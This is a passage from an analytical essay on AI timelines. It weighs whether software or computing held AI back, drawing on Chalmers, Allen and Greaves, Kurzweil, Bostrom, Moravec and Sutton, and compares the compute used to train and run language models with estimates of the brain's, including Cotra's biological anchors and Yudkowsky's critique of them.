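David Chalmers, another critic on Sandberg's list, was concerned about missing algorithms rather than the quality of ordinary programs. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) called software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI and said that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Chalmers therefore considered hardware trends a bad guide to when AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

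Chalmers expected the software to take longer because of the history of AI, but a lack of computing power could also explain that history, as Bostrom had argued. By 2010 a few supercomputers had reached the lower estimates of the brain's computing power, but hardly any AI researchers could use them. Slow progress up to then therefore can't show whether the field was limited by algorithms or by computing power.

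At least one of the right algorithms already existed. Backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to a network's error and adjusts it accordingly, had been well known since the 1980s, and developers still use it to train language models. But in 2010 hardly anyone could have known how well it would work on networks as large as today's, because nobody had tried it on any close to that size.

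Finding an algorithm doesn't necessarily require understanding a mind, and Chalmers never claimed it did. He argued elsewhere in the paper that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should eventually be able to produce it too.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware is not enough, because creating the software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, appeared in Technology Review in October 2011 as a reply to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed that of humans. The quotation is from *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints parts of both sides' articles.

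AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) identifies three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain from scans, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045. They argued that scanning would not remove the need for understanding, because a modeller must also know how the scanned parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose full anatomy a person could draw without being able to simulate its flight.

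They called their reason for expecting slow progress the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step becomes harder. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say this is already happening with the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. They also argue, in passages reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, that major conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive when predicted, and that a new theory sometimes forces scientists to reopen questions they thought they had settled.

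Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book, which already answered critics of this kind. He also denied that he wanted to simulate an entire brain without understanding it, and said that AI engineers would borrow the methods that brain researchers found. He compared irregular discoveries to the molecules of a gas, which is highly predictable as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

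The price of computing is predictable in somewhat the same way as a gas. A gas has so many molecules that no single one matters, and the price of computing depends on thousands of small improvements, so a failure in one place can be offset elsewhere. If intelligent software depends on two or three essential ideas, however, a delay in one can't be offset by progress on the others, which makes its arrival harder to predict.

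The complexity brake is just as hard to test. AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves described progress only in qualitative terms, so a reader can't tell whether slow progress toward a distant goal would reach it before or after 2045.

### Kurzweil's case for a short lag

According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil claimed in his 2005 book that brain-scanning tools were doubling their resolution in space and time every year, that databases of brain information were growing at a similar pace, and that working models followed soon after the data.

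Kurzweil's favourite example was Lloyd Watts's software models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. When Watts used them as the first stage of a speech-recognition system, the system could pick out one speaker against background noise, which Kurzweil said no earlier system could do. In 2001 Kurzweil considered thirty years a conservative estimate for producing detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions.

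Recordings of brain activity have not kept up with this schedule. Doubling every year from 2008 to 2025 would have multiplied the data they capture by about 130,000, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimated a hundredfold gain, or one doubling every two and a half years. The comparison is inexact, because Kurzweil was talking about the resolution of scans and the size of databases. But the slow progress of brain emulation suggests that turning data into working models has also been harder than he expected.

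AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil argued that understanding was growing fast but never estimated what year there would be enough of it. Even a correct growth rate would therefore not have given him a date for the software.

In his reply to Allen, he also argued that algorithms were improving. He cited a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which used an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel about linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

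This example is a single problem and a best case, so it doesn't show the average gain. It also comes from a field in which mathematicians already knew in 1988 how to get the right answer and only needed to get it faster, whereas nobody then had even a slow program for human-level intelligence. Researchers have since measured large gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms too, although Moravec thought that the pace of AI progress depended mainly on how quickly researchers got faster computers.

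### How much design information does a brain need?

Another way to estimate the wait is to estimate how much software there is to find. Kurzweil thought the human genome set an upper limit. *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, a 2010 critique by the biologist PZ Myers, quotes the steps of his calculation. Each of the genome's three billion base pairs can take four values and so holds two bits, for a total that Kurzweil rounded to 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and he thought it would compress to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, giving 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

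The brain's connections contain far more information than the genome, so the genome can't list them one by one. In his reply to Allen, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reprints in part, Kurzweil concluded that the brain's design must be highly repetitive. He thought the cortex contained about a billion pattern-recognizing units built to similar plans, and that the cerebellum repeated a few arrangements of neurons billions of times. Experience then adds a great deal of information, but he said AI systems could learn from experience too.

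The difference greatly affects how long the job takes. The table uses Turing's rate of sixty people each writing 1,000 bits a day.

| What people would have to write | Size in bits | Time for sixty programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's program for the imitation game | 10⁹ | 46 years |
| Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's design | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 years |
| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 37 million years |

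Kurzweil's argument is a good reason to reject the last row as a description of the programmers' task. Brains develop without a plan that specifies every synapse, so engineers should not need one either.

Myers considered the whole approach mistaken. He wrote that the genome is "not the program; it's the data". It contains a set of molecular tools, and a brain develops only as billions of cells use those tools, respond to one another and react to their surroundings. Deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all of that development. His example was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Biologists could not tell what it does from its sequence, and had to find out by altering one protein and measuring the effect on others. At the time, nobody could reliably predict even a protein's folded shape from its sequence.

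Myers and Kurzweil were partly arguing about different claims. Kurzweil wanted to learn from the brain itself, and he accepted that the path from genome to brain was not straightforward. He used the genome only to put an upper limit on the amount of information in the brain's design. But Myers's objection also weakens that limit, because a genome is enough only in a living cell, which already has the chemistry needed to act on it. A programmer would have to supply the relevant parts of that chemistry separately. This might add only a modest amount of information, since much of the chemistry just keeps cells alive, but nobody has measured it.

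Kurzweil's figure of a million lines of code suggests that the brain's design is small enough for people to manage, since a large company can write that much in a year. But even a small design can be hard to find, and people would still have to work out which lines to write.

Protein folding has since become a good example of how to get round such a problem. In 2020, AlphaFold, a neural network from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. Its developers trained it on proteins with known shapes, without first working out a complete theory of folding. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence, which is a harder task than predicting its shape.

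### What the cortex can learn

Bostrom had a more direct reason to think that the brain's design might be simple. In the 1998 paper that also contains his hardware forecast, he thought the cortex was too plastic for every mental ability to depend on its own complicated inborn wiring. Plastic here means that regions of the cortex can take on new functions when their inputs change. If each ability did have its own wiring, programmers would have to discover and reproduce every piece.

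Bostrom cited an experiment on newborn ferrets in which researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Neurons there became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. Young children often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over the lost functions. Bostrom added that the cortex has much the same structure across regions and even across mammal species.

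If the same kind of tissue can learn to see, hear or read Braille, then most of an adult brain's specialized structure comes from experience. Neuroscientists would have to supply only the learning rules and a rough initial layout. This is why Bostrom's 1997 "wild guess" for the neuroscience was as short as fifteen years.

The evidence has limits, some of which Bostrom mentioned. People who lose the hippocampus, an older structure beneath the cortex, can no longer form new memories of facts and events, and no other region takes over. Whales have larger cortices than humans but nothing like human language. Bostrom suggested that a few simple differences might explain this, such as a stronger drive in humans to learn about abstract relationships. He may be right, but engineers would still have to find those differences.

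Bostrom also expected the learning rule to come from the brain. He thought backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but slowed down badly in larger ones, and that it needed more detailed feedback than the real world usually provides. He was right that a fairly uniform network can learn many different skills, but the rule that made this possible was backpropagation, which he had rejected. Engineers have since used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, with ordinary text as the source of feedback. Neuroscientists still do not know exactly how the brain learns.

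### Software without understanding

Allen and Kurzweil both expected engineers to get important parts of intelligent software by studying the brain, so their disagreement about AI was largely about how fast neuroscience would advance. Bostrom's forecast also relied on neuroscience, but less than either of theirs did. Shannon had a similar worry in 1963, because he thought nobody would know how to connect the artificial neurons.

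A few people questioned this premise at the time. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. He was right that people can sometimes build a thing before they can explain it, but scanning was a weak example, because brain modellers have found that a scan leaves out much of what they need to know about the brain's parts.

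Learned systems are much stronger evidence against the premise, because engineers built them without first understanding how they would work. A language model's engineers choose an architecture, a collection of text and a goal, such as predicting the next word. Backpropagation then sets the parameters. The engineers do not know in advance what most of those parameters will do, and other researchers spend years studying finished models to find out.

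Neuroscience did contribute. Artificial neurons began in the 1940s as simplified models of nerve cells, and the designers of early image-recognition networks borrowed the idea of successive layers of feature detectors from studies of the visual cortex. But both ideas were decades old when Allen and Greaves wrote, and the advances of the following years did not require a deeper theory of human cognition.

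Without a scientific account of how people converse, translate or program, engineers have produced software that does all three. These are central examples of human cognition, so building software with a large part of human intelligence does not require the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. They were writing about software superior to human intelligence in general, and the abilities that today's models lack may still require that understanding, but nobody has shown that they do.

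Without this premise, the complexity brake is an argument about neuroscience. It may well explain why brain emulation is so slow, but it gives no reason to expect the same delay for a machine that learns from text. The genome and the plastic cortex remain useful evidence that a program for learning can be much smaller than the knowledge it acquires, but neither can be used to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Lanier's complaints still apply to the ordinary software around a model and to any program that people write by hand.

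Chalmers's argument holds up better, because he said only that we needed the right algorithms. Somebody still has to find an architecture and a training method that work, and nobody can schedule that discovery. But researchers usually test a method by training networks with it, and a method that fails on a small network may succeed on a large one. They may therefore need better hardware to discover the software as well as to run it.

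## Does an intelligent machine need as much computing as a brain?

Running a strong language model takes less computing than most estimates of what a brain does, but training one usually takes more than a brain would perform in a lifetime. The two-stage forecasts compared a computer with a brain that had already learned, so their hardware dates left out the computing needed for training.

### What training costs

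Developers feed text to a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token, with one multiplication and one addition. Reading or writing a token therefore takes about two FLOPs per parameter. Training adds backpropagation, which takes about four more, and this gives the usual approximation:

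training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

After training, writing one token took 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the training used as much computing as writing 900 billion tokens. A computer running at Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would have needed ten years to complete the training.

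### Thirty years at the speed of a brain

The closest human counterpart to training compute is all the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

OpenAI and xAI have not published the training compute of their best-known models. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). By these estimates, training GPT-4 took as much computing as a brain does in 20 lifetimes, and training Grok 4 took as much as a brain does in 500. The table gives the results for lower and higher estimates of the brain's speed.

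| Brain estimate | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-3, in lifetimes | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 3 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 20 | 500 |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/70 | 1 | 25 |
| Bostrom's upper figure, 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/300 | 1/5 | 5 |
| Dettmers, 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/3,000,000 | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

By every estimate except Dettmers's, training Grok 4 took more computing than a person's brain performs in 30 years. The figures leave out the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one.

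The comparison is unfair in two opposite ways. A brain uses much of its computing to see, move and keep the body alive, while GPT-4 learned mainly from text. But the brain's lifetime total does not include the evolution that shaped the brain before birth.

Most of the difference comes from the number of examples, since developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens and each one takes computing to process.

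### What running costs

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the strongest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) when it came out in January 2026. It has about a trillion parameters but is not dense. Its designers used a mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. About 32 billion parameters are active for any one token. At 50 tokens per second, roughly ten times as fast as people read, the model needs:

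2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is a thirtieth of Moravec's brain estimate, about 1/300 of Carlsmith's central figure and about 1/6,000 of Kurzweil's. It is also below 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Each new token takes more computing in a long text, because a transformer also compares it with the earlier ones. After 100,000 tokens, these comparisons can take several times as much computing as the parameters do. But even ten times the basic figure would be only a third of Moravec's estimate.

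An RTX 5080 graphics card has far more computing power than the basic arithmetic requires, but its 16 gigabytes of memory can't hold the model's trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even at four bits each.

Kimi K2.5 shows that a computer can converse, translate and write programs with less arithmetic than a brain is thought to do. It can't do everything a person can, however, so its speed is not an estimate of what human-level intelligence needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had argued that a computer should be able to do such tasks with less arithmetic than a brain. Neurons are slow, so a brain has to use many of them at once. Yudkowsky (2021) pointed out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a fast processor can imitate 1,000 parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parts working in parallel generally can't imitate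 1,000 sequential steps by doing them all at once. Some tasks may therefore take a brain much more computation than a chip.

Training K2.5 took far more computation than running it does. Moonshot used about 30 trillion tokens, including those for the earlier model on which it built K2.5. Using the active parameters, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or six lifetimes of brain computation at Carlsmith's figure. A computer just fast enough to run K2.5 at 50 tokens per second would take 57,000 years to train it.

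### Parameters and synapses

Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, one for every 100 to 1,000 synapses in a human brain. It can write computer programs, although it would be only about the size of a mouse's brain if a parameter were equivalent to a synapse.

A model's parameters and a brain's synapses are only loosely comparable. A parameter stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse keeps changing as the animal learns, and its effect depends on the timing of recent signals. A transformer also applies the same parameters to every token in a passage. A synapse connects only two neurons, so a brain that needs the same skill in two places needs two sets of synapses.

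The number of parameters is also a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind compared two of the company's language models that had taken about the same amount of computing to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most tests.

A brain may have far more synapses than a machine would need for the same abilities, because a large network is the only way to learn enough from one lifetime of experience. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in information faster, whereas developers can train a smaller model on more text.

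### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on total training compute instead of speed. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which her colleague Holden Karnofsky describes in *Forecasting Transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. To estimate this, she asked how much computing it took to "train" the human brain.

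That question has no single answer, so Cotra used six, called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines the lifetime anchor as the computing a brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this is again about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so that much computing would have cost $10 million. Several companies could already have paid that, but none had transformative AI. She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, and GPT-4 later used 20 times as much computing without being transformative.

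Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three neural network anchors. For these, she estimated how many parameters a network about as fast as the brain would have, then used measurements of existing networks to estimate how many training examples it would need. Yudkowsky describes a typical case as 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion rounds of training. If each round processed one token, the usual formula would give about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 36 times the estimate for Grok 4.

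Cotra's three versions assume that a model has to act for seconds, hours or years before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Trainers can check a guess at the next word almost at once, but they might have to wait months to judge a scientific project. A training example that lasts an hour takes 3,600 times as much computing as one that lasts a second.

The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all animals since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was something like a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time. If each nervous system did 10⁴ FLOP/s, the total over about 10¹⁶ seconds is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave this anchor 10% of the weight, and another 10% to an anchor that uses the size of the genome as the number of parameters. The last 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

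Cotra turned these amounts into dates by projecting the price of computing, how much companies would spend on it and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other accounts put the median at 2050 or 2053.

The weights given to the anchors matter a great deal, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra assumes, falling hardware prices alone would take about 140 years to close that gap. Estimates based on the brain set the ends of the range, but where the median falls within it is largely a matter of judgement.

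### Her revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Little of the change had to do with the brain. The most important reason was that she had originally pictured a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research. If such systems made the field ten times as productive, it could do the remaining ten years of work in one.

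She also thought short training horizons were more likely to be enough. An AI system that writes and tests software gets quick feedback, so it may not have to practise on projects lasting months. She gave more weight to language models with a horizon of about a second, scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

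The Chinchilla result, by contrast, pushed Cotra's forecast later. Her 2020 report assumed that a network with ten times as many parameters needed about six times as much data, but the DeepMind team found that it needed ten times as much. Because she had fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, more data per parameter meant more computing. One reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found this hard to accept, since researchers had just discovered how to reach a given level of performance with less computing. Another concluded instead that a model much smaller than a brain might be enough. The second reader was right about where the field was heading, since Kimi K2.5 has about one three-hundredth of the parameters in Yudkowsky's example.

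### Why Yudkowsky thought the method could not work

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, from Moravec's forecasts to Cotra's. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing, but they have no comparable graph of knowledge about building minds. They also can't infer from the brain how much computing engineers will need, because evolution built the brain by different methods.

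His best-known example is power. Nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive when computers could draw 20 watts, as the brain does. People see that this is silly because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computing, and he thought comparing the two on computing seemed reasonable only because of that ignorance.

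Yudkowsky also expected the anchors to be too high. Researchers look for the cheapest method and build on what they learn, so by 2040 they would no longer be using the methods of 2020 on a vast scale. Cotra had allowed for progress by assuming that the computing needed for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this rule to the past and found it implied that methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers in 2006 could have matched any achievement of 2021 with 50 times the computing. He didn't believe that. This is a good objection to a single halving time, because some improvements make possible a task that no affordable amount of computing could have managed before.

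He mentioned the mixture of experts as an example of a method that needs less computing, though he doubted it would prove useful. It is now common in large models, including Kimi K2.5, where it cuts the arithmetic for each token to about a thirtieth of what a dense model of the same size would need.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the anchors were meant to put limits on the date, not to pinpoint it. He argued that if a company can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force in some year, someone will probably have built transformative AI by then, by that route or a cheaper one. He said his own median was 40 years away, while others who had used the same report had medians of 15 years or less.

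He agreed that the 20-watt forecast was absurd but denied that it was a fair parallel. He would take an estimate based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as computers used more power, if machines had shown insect-like abilities while using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thought computing met conditions like these. He was also more confident that engineers could roughly match the brain's efficiency in using computing than its efficiency in using energy.

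One reader replied that evolution and human research search for designs so differently that the computing one needs is a poor guide to the computing the other needs. Karnofsky did not think the difference mattered much for an upper limit. If evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computing, he would guess that people could do it with no more.

The evolution anchor is a reasonable upper limit in principle, but it may be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that animals evolved in a world, so anyone repeating the process would have to simulate that world as well as the brains. Karnofsky's argument for the neural network anchors also depends on the brute-force method working at all. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

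Models using much more computing have since become far more capable than GPT-3. That counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion, though developers also changed their training methods, so nobody has tested the 2020 method alone at that scale. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that progress has mostly followed measurable trends and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050.

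Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mainly to algorithms. She assumed that effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of more than 200. An updated version of her model that uses the newer figures gives 2030. Her largest error was therefore in the rate at which people learn to build AI, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. Researchers have since found ways to estimate that rate, so he was too pessimistic about measuring it, but comparisons with the brain had not helped Cotra estimate it.

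Alexander also rules out the seconds-long horizon, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't generally intelligent. But he confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model must act during training before it gets useful feedback. Developers trained these systems largely to predict the next token, and then on longer tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Their ability to do hours-long tasks after such training supports Cotra's 2022 view that models can learn a lot from training with short horizons.

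### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Even with the right software, a computer as fast as a brain would have been too slow to train today's systems. Given the complete design and training text for GPT-4, Roadrunner, the brain-speed supercomputer of 2008, would have needed more than 600 years to train the model. Training it in three months takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of 2,500 brains by Carlsmith's estimate.

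Brain-scale hardware was not necessary for running these systems either. Kimi K2.5 needs less computing speed to run than any estimate for the brain in the table. Training did need much faster machines, at least with the methods developers had, but the amount of computing depended on how many parameters and tokens they used, and nothing about the brain determined either number. If Dettmers is right about the brain, no computer has yet reached brain scale, so developers built all of these systems on slower machines.

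The hardware milestone that mattered was therefore the date when a company could afford to run about 10²⁵ FLOP in a few months, and none of the two-stage forecasts included that date. Kurzweil's milestone, a $1,000 computer with the speed of a brain, is too slow to train such a model and faster than necessary to run one.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, which also produces a hardware overhang even when the software isn't delayed. A computer that could train Kimi K2.5 in three months can do enough arithmetic to run about 230,000 copies of it at 50 tokens per second each. Limits on memory and communication would reduce that number considerably, but when training ended, the owner would still have far more computing power than one copy needs.

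## Has AI improved through better software or through more computing?

Better software and more computing have both contributed a great deal, though more computing has probably done more for language models since 2012. Their effects are hard to separate, because the most valuable new methods save little computing on a small machine and a great deal on a large one. AI researchers may also have taken so long to find good software partly because they lacked the computers they needed.

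### Moravec's case for raw power

As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec tried to make a computer see and decided that it was far too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, each covering a whole image of a million points. One such operation subtracts the local average brightness from each point, which brings out edges. The PDP-10, his laboratory's mainframe, took about 160 seconds to do one:

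10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

The computer was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered this figure to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. For intelligent nervous systems in general, he estimated the gap at a factor of about a million.

Moravec compared AI to early aviation. An aeroplane with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design to leave the ground, but "with enough power anything will fly", and builders can then improve the design by experiment. He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on shortcuts that might not exist, and that a faster machine would let them run rival methods and keep the ones that worked. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that early researchers had suspected their machines were too small, but that wishful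 thinking had since obscured the idea.

Hans Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed with him and thought the field needed new ideas more than faster computers. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts McCarthy's joke that existing computers were good enough and the field only needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. But he accepted that the quickest route might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

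McCarthy's best objection was that a slow computer can still run the right program slowly. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 should have needed only 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one picture completely. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he could have demonstrated a brute-force solution to vision if he knew one.

McCarthy was right that nobody had such a program in 1976, but his two-day figure included only the time to run it. Modern vision programs get their abilities from training on a huge number of pictures, and that training would have taken the PDP-10 thousands of years.

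Moravec noted in his 1998 paper that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about one million instructions per second. A computer of that speed cost millions of dollars in the 1960s and about $1,000 in 1990. Funding had shrunk while the number of research groups grew, so each group bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Because of this standstill, Moravec and Bostrom blamed AI's early failures on computers with the power of an insect's brain. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Programs that read text, recognized speech and drove vehicles then began to work.

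Chess supports Moravec's argument, because computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until one beat the world champion in 1997, while most other AI stalled. Moravec credited a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. But chess was also an easier case, because its rules are fixed and programmers knew early on that looking further ahead would improve play. Programmers working on vision and speech had no equally obvious way to use a faster computer.

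### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, made the same case more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computing work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but within a few years computing becomes much cheaper, and the built-in knowledge makes the program harder to scale up.

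Sutton took his examples from four fields. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes for neural networks.

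Moravec had noticed a similar change in programs that read printed text. On computers running at ten million instructions per second, the good ones relied on hand-designed feature detectors. Once computers passed 100 million, programs that learned from examples replaced them. More computing therefore changed which kind of software worked best.

Software still matters in Sutton's argument, which is about what kind of software researchers should write. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but people had to invent workable versions of both. Even the convolutional networks in his vision example include some human design. They apply the same filters across a whole image because people know that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

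Sutton's examples are also all successes. Other teams have simulated brain-sized networks on some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but none has reported one that could recognize an object or learn a skill. More computing helps only when a method can turn it into ability. Sutton claims that such a method can be much simpler than the minds it imitates, so people may have less software to find than the pessimists expected.

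### Why neural networks had to wait

Neural networks are a good test of these arguments because researchers had the main training method, backpropagation, in the 1980s but did not succeed widely with it until after 2012. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for about a week, using two video-game graphics cards. Its basic design resembled that of a network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989.

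Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 matching AlexNet took 44 times less computing, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). AlexNet's original training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long older computers would have needed for that training. It counts one instruction as one FLOP, which overstates their speed, and ignores their lack of memory.

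| Computer | AlexNet as trained in 2012 | With the methods of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI research computer, 1960–1990 | 16,000 years | 360 years |
| AI research computer, 1998 | 32 years | 9 months |
| Fastest supercomputer of December 1997 | 4 days | 2 hours |

Before 1990, even the software of 2019 would not have been enough to match AlexNet on the computers that AI researchers had. This supports Moravec's explanation for those decades. By 1998, a patient researcher with much better methods might have matched it on ordinary equipment. The fastest supercomputer that year could have trained AlexNet without any improvement in methods, but it belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

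Researchers in 1998 would still have lacked AlexNet's training photographs, which came from the web and were labelled by tens of thousands of online workers. Data was thus a third requirement, alongside software and computing. Brain emulation also requires data, but that data is much harder to get.

Some of the software was missing too. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained LeCun's 1989 network with modern training techniques, without making it bigger, and its error rate fell by 60%, according to Ho and colleagues. So better methods could have helped even in 1989, but only with small problems such as reading digits.

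### A billionfold gain with little to show for it

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg argued that better hardware had improved AI much less than its supporters claimed. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that AI depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could do the work of 1,000 people working for ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next.

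His comparison overstates the computing power that AI had received. AI programs ran at about the same speed in 1990 as in 1970. Even if their computing power had doubled every year after 1990, it would have grown only about a millionfold by 2010.

By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 in 2025 took about a billion times as much computing as training AlexNet in 2012. Over that period, neural networks went from labelling photographs to holding conversations and writing computer programs. Few people would call that improvement small, but intelligence has no unit of measurement, so nobody can say whether the improvement was as large as the increase in computing.

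Sandberg's observation was fair in 2010, but it is no longer good evidence that hardware does little for AI. Methods also improved between AlexNet and Grok 4, so we can't attribute all the progress to hardware.

### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much computing a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets the same score with half the computing, efficiency has doubled.

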